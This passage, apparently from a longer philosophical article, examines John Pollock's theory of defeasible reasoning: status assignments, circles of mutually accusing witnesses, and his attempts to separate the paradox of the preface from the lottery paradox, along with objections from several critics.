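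The same thing happens when three witnesses call one another unreliable in a circle. Jones says that Smith is unreliable, Smith says that Robertson is, and Robertson says that Jones is. Smith also says that it is raining. If Jones's accusation is undefeated, it defeats Smith's. Robertson's accusation is then undefeated and defeats Jones's, which is a contradiction. Assuming that Jones's accusation is defeated also leads to a contradiction. All three accusations therefore remain unmarked, and so does "it is raining". The reasoner withholds belief about whether it is raining, as Pollock thought they should.

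An unmarked node can still block others, because rule 2 requires every defeater to be marked defeated. "John is not credible" is unmarked, so his statement about the suspect is unmarked too, and the reasoner correctly does not believe it.

But this also means that "defeated outright" now covers more than one kind of defeat. Pollock counts an unmarked node as defeated outright because no assignment marks it undefeated, although he had introduced outright defeat as the kind that removes an argument's power to block others. He also says his definition implies that a node is undefeated whenever its premises are undefeated and its defeaters are all defeated outright. "The elephant looks pink" is a counterexample, since it meets both conditions but is not undefeated. Koons lists a version of the same principle, which fails for the same reason.

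### Later revisions

Prakken and Horty report a proof by Jakobovits that status assignments are equivalent to preferred semantics, which Dung had developed independently. Preferred semantics accepts as many arguments as can be consistently defended. But Pollock was not satisfied, because his theory treated circles of witnesses differently depending on whether the number of witnesses was odd or even.

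Prakken and Horty illustrate the problem with a criminal case. Albert says that the suspect hit the victim, and Donald denies it. If Albert and Bob each call the other unreliable, some assignments accept Albert's testimony about the suspect and others accept Donald's, so the reasoner believes neither. Suppose instead that Albert calls Bob unreliable, Bob calls Carole unreliable, and Carole calls Albert unreliable. The three accusations are then unmarked, so no assignment can accept Albert's testimony about the suspect. The only assignment accepts Donald's, and the reasoner believes that the suspect did not hit the victim.

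Pollock found this difference counterintuitive, as Baroni and Giacomin had in 2005. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon disagreed, telling Prakken and Horty that odd circles are paradoxes and even ones are dilemmas. This seems right for a single witness who denies his own credibility, but less convincing for three witnesses, since they could all be unreliable and adding Carole to the circle does not make Donald more trustworthy.

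Pollock revised the theory again in 2009 and called the result a recursive semantics. In *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* (2010), he calls it the "critical-link semantics" and describes it as his most recent proposal. He also says that most theories of defeasible reasoning differ only in how they handle loops of inference and defeat, if one ignores differences in strength between arguments.

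The problem with the museum case also returns in the 1994 theory. Prakken and Horty credit Martin Caminada with showing in 2005 that a self-defeating argument can still block unrelated beliefs if both of the arguments it joins are unmarked. Suppose John says that he is not credible and that it is raining, while Mary says that she is not credible and that it is not raining. Both claims about the weather are unmarked, so the argument from them to "the museum is closed" is also unmarked and prevents the reasoner from believing that the museum is open. The 1991 theory handled this case correctly because it excluded every argument that contained such a conflict.

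Some later systems exclude self-defeating arguments. *Defeasible Logic Programming* (García and Simari, 2004) describes a programming language for defeasible argument and proves that no argument in it can defeat itself. An argument must be consistent with the program's established facts and strict rules, so it cannot use both "it is raining" and "it is not raining" to conclude that the museum is closed. But defeat in this language always involves contradictory conclusions. The language therefore avoids the pink elephant problem by leaving out the kind of undercutting defeat that creates it.

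## The paradox of the preface and how it differs from the lottery

Collective defeat gives a plausible answer about lottery tickets, but the same reasoning seems to threaten nearly everything people believe. This problem arises in the paradox of the preface, which David Makinson published in 1965. In Pollock's version, a careful author is confident of every claim in his new book. A friend who works on probability points out that such a long and interesting book almost certainly contains a mistake. The author cannot tell which claims are doubtful, so the friend concludes that the author is not justified in believing any of them.

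As in the lottery, we have good reason to believe each claim and good reason to think that at least one is false. Pollock rejected the friend's conclusion. His only reason for believing that Alaska exists was that he had read about it, and he thought it would be absurd to stop believing this because books contain mistakes.

By 1991 Pollock had realised that the problem extends well beyond books. Suppose that colour vision is at most 99.9 percent reliable. The chance that 10,000 independent colour judgments are all correct is then at most 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.0045 percent, so the statistical syllogism gives a very strong reason to believe that at least one is wrong. Every colour judgment belongs to some set of 10,000, so collective defeat would leave none of them justified. The same would happen to any other kind of defeasible reasoning known to go wrong occasionally.

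### Supposing that the other judgments are true

The argument against the last of the 10,000 judgments has three steps:

1. Nearly all sets of 10,000 colour judgments contain an error, so this one does.
2. Judgments 1 to 9,999 are true.
3. Therefore judgment 10,000 is false.

Pollock's solution is that step 2 undermines step 1. If the first 9,999 judgments are true, only the last one can be wrong, so the chance that the set contains an error drops from 99.995 percent to 0.1 percent. This more specific information is a subproperty defeater for the inference in step 1, and it cannot itself support "this set contains an error", since 0.1 percent is far below one half.

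In the corresponding argument about a lottery, the premises are that some ticket will win and that tickets 1 to 999,999 will lose, and the conclusion is that the last ticket will win. The second premise does not weaken the first, because even if those tickets all lose, some ticket is still certain to win, and it can only be the last one.

Pollock concluded that the two paradoxes differ in whether the propositions involved are negatively relevant to one another. In the lottery, the predictions that tickets will lose are negatively relevant because each losing ticket makes the remaining tickets more likely to win. The colour judgments are independent, and the claims in a book tend to support one another if they are related at all.

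Pollock first found this solution in 1986 by comparing the preface with the gambler's fallacy. Suppose that a fair coin has landed heads five times and is about to be tossed a sixth time. The chance that six tosses include a tail is 63/64, so a gambler infers that there will be a tail, and that it must come on the last toss. But given the five heads, that chance is only 1/2. The gambler has reasoned from the general probability and ignored more specific information.

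Turning this into a proof took more work than Pollock expected, because his probabilities concern kinds of things, such as books of a certain sort, rather than particular books. He had to show that listing a book's claims one by one does not distort the probability. To see how a distortion could arise, suppose the number 1 is paired with one object and the number 2 with two. Two of the three pairs contain an even number, but only one of the two numbers is even. Pollock avoided the problem by considering only books with the same number of claims, so that each book counts equally.

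### Three explanations of the same verdict

The gambler saw the first five tosses, but the author has no comparable assurance about the other claims in the book, which are the claims the paradox calls into question. Pollock therefore had to explain how claims that are in question can still defeat the argument against them, and he gave three explanations in eight years.

In 1986 Pollock held that undercutting defeaters take precedence over rebutting ones. His example is a badly designed warning light in a room that sometimes fills with green poison gas. The light is green when the air is clear and white when there is gas, but a white light seen through green gas looks green, so the owners have put a television camera right in front of it. Suppose the light looks green through the window and white on the screen. These appearances support contradictory conclusions, but if the light is white,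 there is gas in the room and the view through the window is unreliable. Pollock thought it obvious that we should trust the camera.

The verdict is obvious, but the example does not need Pollock's principle to support it. Anyone who understands the system knows that the light looks green through the window whether or not there is gas, which is reason enough to ignore the view through the window, whatever the camera shows. Pollock's diagram of the case leaves this reason out, and without it his later theory does not favour the camera. The 1994 rules allow one status assignment in which the light is white and another in which it is green, so the reasoner would have to withhold belief.

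In 1991, Pollock relied instead on indirect defeat, his rule for arguments that undermine their own steps. The argument against the last judgment uses the other 9,999 as premises. Pollock adds only the 0.1 percent figure, which nobody disputes, and together these defeat the argument's first step. Someone who offers this argument cannot object that the other judgments are in dispute, because the argument depends on them. The argument is therefore defeated outright, and the colour judgments stand.

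This is a better explanation than the first, but Pollock abandoned the rules behind it in 1994. His replacement uses status assignments, and he illustrated it with a case of only three claims. Any two of the claims, together with "at least one claim is false", give an argument that the third is false. The same two claims also give a subproperty defeater for "at least one claim is false". There are three possibilities to check:

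- **No claim is defeated.** Any two claims then defeat "at least one claim is false", so the arguments against the claims fail. This is consistent.
- **Only claim 1 is defeated.** Claims 2 and 3 still defeat "at least one claim is false". The argument against claim 1 needs that premise, so nothing defeats claim 1 after all.
- **Claims 1 and 2 are both defeated.** The argument against claim 1 needs claim 2, so it fails, and again nothing defeats claim 1. The same holds if all three claims are defeated.

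Leaving some nodes unmarked adds no further assignments, because every consistent partial marking is part of the first assignment. So there is exactly one assignment, which accepts all three claims and rejects "at least one claim is false". A lottery with three tickets has three assignments. The result for the claims holds for any larger number of them, because every argument against one claim relies on the others. The view through the window, by contrast, does not rely on the camera, so the 1994 rules treat the warning light differently.

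### Believing that a book contains no errors

Pollock let reasoners join their conclusions, so an author who may believe each claim in a book may also believe that the book contains no errors. Pollock accepted this even for the kind of book that usually contains mistakes. He suggested that it seems paradoxical only because people confuse the general probability that a book of this kind contains an error, which is high, with the probability that this particular book does. We normally infer the second probability from the first, but Pollock held that this inference fails here because every claim in the book is warranted. He concluded that the probability of an error in this book is zero.

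Suppose you know only that a book is a long work of history, and that 99 percent of such books contain an error. You should expect this one to contain an error too. You then read it and, having no particular reason to doubt any of its claims, accept each one on the author's word. By Pollock's reasoning, the probability of an error is now zero, which is strange because you have not checked anything.

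Pollock argues that anyone who believed a billion-dollar lottery ticket would lose would have to refuse it, whatever the prize. This argument also counts against him here. Suppose someone offers you an even-money bet that your last 10,000 colour judgments include a mistake. The bet wins 99.995 percent of the time, but if you are justified in believing that there was no mistake, then by the same reasoning you should refuse it. Pollock needed an enormous prize to make refusing the lottery ticket look foolish, whereas here an ordinary bet is enough. If he replied that you should bet according to the general probability, then you could also believe that your lottery ticket will lose and still buy it, and his argument about the lottery would fail.

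Talbott (2005) describes a similar objection in a review of David Christensen's 2004 book *Putting Logic in its Place*. Christensen imagines a historian, Professor X, who knows that every earlier book in the field contained several errors. X also knows that two colleagues check their facts more carefully, and expects errors even in their new books. If rational beliefs must be consistent and include everything that follows from them, X must nevertheless believe that X's own new book has no errors. Talbott lists Pollock among the philosophers who accept this requirement.

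Christensen then adds a large cash prize for any history book in which nobody finds an error within a year. X should expect to win it, and should turn down a good deal on a used car, since X will soon be able to afford a much better one. Christensen argues that the belief cannot be kept apart from the rest of X's thinking, and that it spreads "ripples of intuitive irrationality" through X's other beliefs and plans.

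Talbott finds the example convincing but argues that Christensen's own theory has a similar problem. Christensen wants logic to govern degrees of confidence by requiring them to obey the laws of probability. But psychologists have found that even people with statistical training break those laws in simple cases. A psychologist who knows this should doubt that their own degrees of confidence are fully coherent, although an ideally rational person's would be. Talbott shows that Christensen's ideal is a poor guide for people who know they make mistakes, but this does not make Professor X's belief about the prize any more reasonable.

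Doerpmund also reports an argument in Pollock's favour from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Lehrer's ideal is to accept every truth and reject every falsehood. Someone who accepts that at least one of their beliefs is false has no chance of achieving this, and Lehrer thinks it reasonable not to adopt a policy that is bound to fail. But the chance that all 10,000 colour judgments are right is only about one in 22,000, and if any are wrong, the belief that there are no errors is itself another error.

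Other philosophers, including Makinson, conclude that the author's beliefs can be rational although they are inconsistent. Williams (2018), in *Once you think you're wrong, you must be right*, goes further, arguing that rationality sometimes requires people to hold beliefs they know are inconsistent. He thinks every version of the paradox about books is open to objections, including Makinson's original, and prefers one in which you believe that at least one of your other beliefs is false. Pollock's solution would apply here too, provided that your beliefs are not negatively relevant to one another. It would imply that you should believe you are not mistaken about anything, which is even harder to accept than the claim about the book.

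### A lottery that may have no winner

Even if Pollock is right about the preface, negative relevance may not be what separates it from the lottery. Doerpmund describes a million-ticket lottery in which one draw in a hundred has no winner. Suppose that every ticket except yours loses. Then either yours wins or this is one of the draws without a winner. With N tickets, the chance that yours wins is

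(0.99/N) / (0.01 + 0.99/N),

which is about 0.0099 percent when N is a million. (Doerpmund's formula has 1/N where it should have 0.99/N, but this hardly affects the result.) Your ticket is now about a hundred times more likely to win than before, so the predictions that tickets will lose are negatively relevant to one another. But the chance that any ticket wins has fallen from 99 percent to about 0.01 percent.

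That fall is a subproperty defeater for "some ticket will win", just like the one in the preface. The inference graph also has the same structure, so under Pollock's theory the reasoner should believe that no ticket will win, although 99 percent of draws have a winner. The fall in the chance of an exception produces the defeater, and negative relevance does not always prevent it. In a million-ticket lottery, a one-in-a-million chance of having no winner is enough to bring the chance of an exception below one half.

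Doerpmund extends the argument to any claim whose probability is less than 1. The parcel again has a 99 percent chance of arriving tomorrow, but the day is now divided into 200 slots. If the parcel does not arrive in 199 of them, the chance that it arrives at all is about 33 percent. So the reasoner should conclude that it will not arrive. In Korb's earlier objection to collective defeat, the reasoner was undecided about such cases, but here the reasoner believes something that is 99 percent likely to be false.

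Doerpmund considers a rule against using improbable assumptions to defeat anything, which would block his argument but also Pollock's solution to the preface. The defeater in Doerpmund's argument assumes that all the tickets but one will lose, and the chance of this is only about 1 percent in his lottery. Pollock's solution assumes that 9,999 colour judgments are all true, and the chance of that is even lower, at about 0.0045 percent.

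Pollock might appeal instead to his requirement that properties be projectible, which Doerpmund sets aside as unimportant. "Some ticket will win" amounts to "ticket 1 will win, or ticket 2 will win, or …", and Pollock generally excluded such "either … or" claims. If he excludes this one, the 99 percent figure gives no reason to believe it. But then nothing opposes the predictions that each ticket will lose, so the reasoner can conclude even more easily that they all will.

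The projectibility requirement would help only if it excluded the predictions about individual tickets, and collective defeat would then be unnecessary. Pollock also declined to use projectibility against the claim that a book contains an error. He thought it unclear how the requirement applies to statements that something of a certain kind exists.

The problem also affects ordinary lotteries reported in a newspaper. Suppose one such report in a thousand is false, and half of the false ones describe draws with no winner. If 999,999 particular tickets out of the million lose, the chance that the report is true falls from 99.9 percent to about 0.2 percent. So the predictions about tickets can supply an undercutting defeater for the report they depend on. Pollock's 1994 graph of the newspaper case does not include this defeater. If we add it, the graph has the same kind of loop as the pink elephant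 case, and the reasoner can no longer believe the report. The kind of defeater that solves the preface paradox therefore brings back the problem of how anyone can believe the description of a lottery.

### Lotteries with independent tickets

Scott Goodwin and Eric Neufeld raised a simpler difficulty in a 1996 paper that Kyburg cites. They pointed out that the tickets in many American state and Canadian provincial lotteries are independent of one another, yet the lottery paradox still arises. In lotteries where players pick their own numbers, any number of tickets can win, or none.

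Suppose ten million tickets each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of winning. The chance that at least one wins is about 99.995 percent, the same as the chance of at least one error among the 10,000 colour judgments. In the table, "exception" means a winning ticket or a mistaken judgment.

| Case | Chance of at least one exception | The same chance if all the others are unexceptional |
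|---|---|---|
| A million tickets, exactly one winner | 100% | 100% |
| A million tickets, no winner in one draw in a hundred | 99% | 0.0099% |
| Ten million independent tickets | 99.995% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 colour judgments | 99.995% | 0.1% |

Pollock's theory therefore treats the independent tickets like the colour judgments. A reasoner may believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that nobody will win. Kyburg concludes that Pollock's way of separating the two paradoxes fails.

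Pollock's two arguments about lotteries also conflict in this case. If an independent ticket costs a dollar and pays a billion, it is as good a buy as a ticket in the ordinary lottery. The argument about the billion-dollar ticket therefore implies that nobody is justified in believing that the independent ticket will lose, whereas the criterion of negative relevance implies that everybody is justified in believing it.
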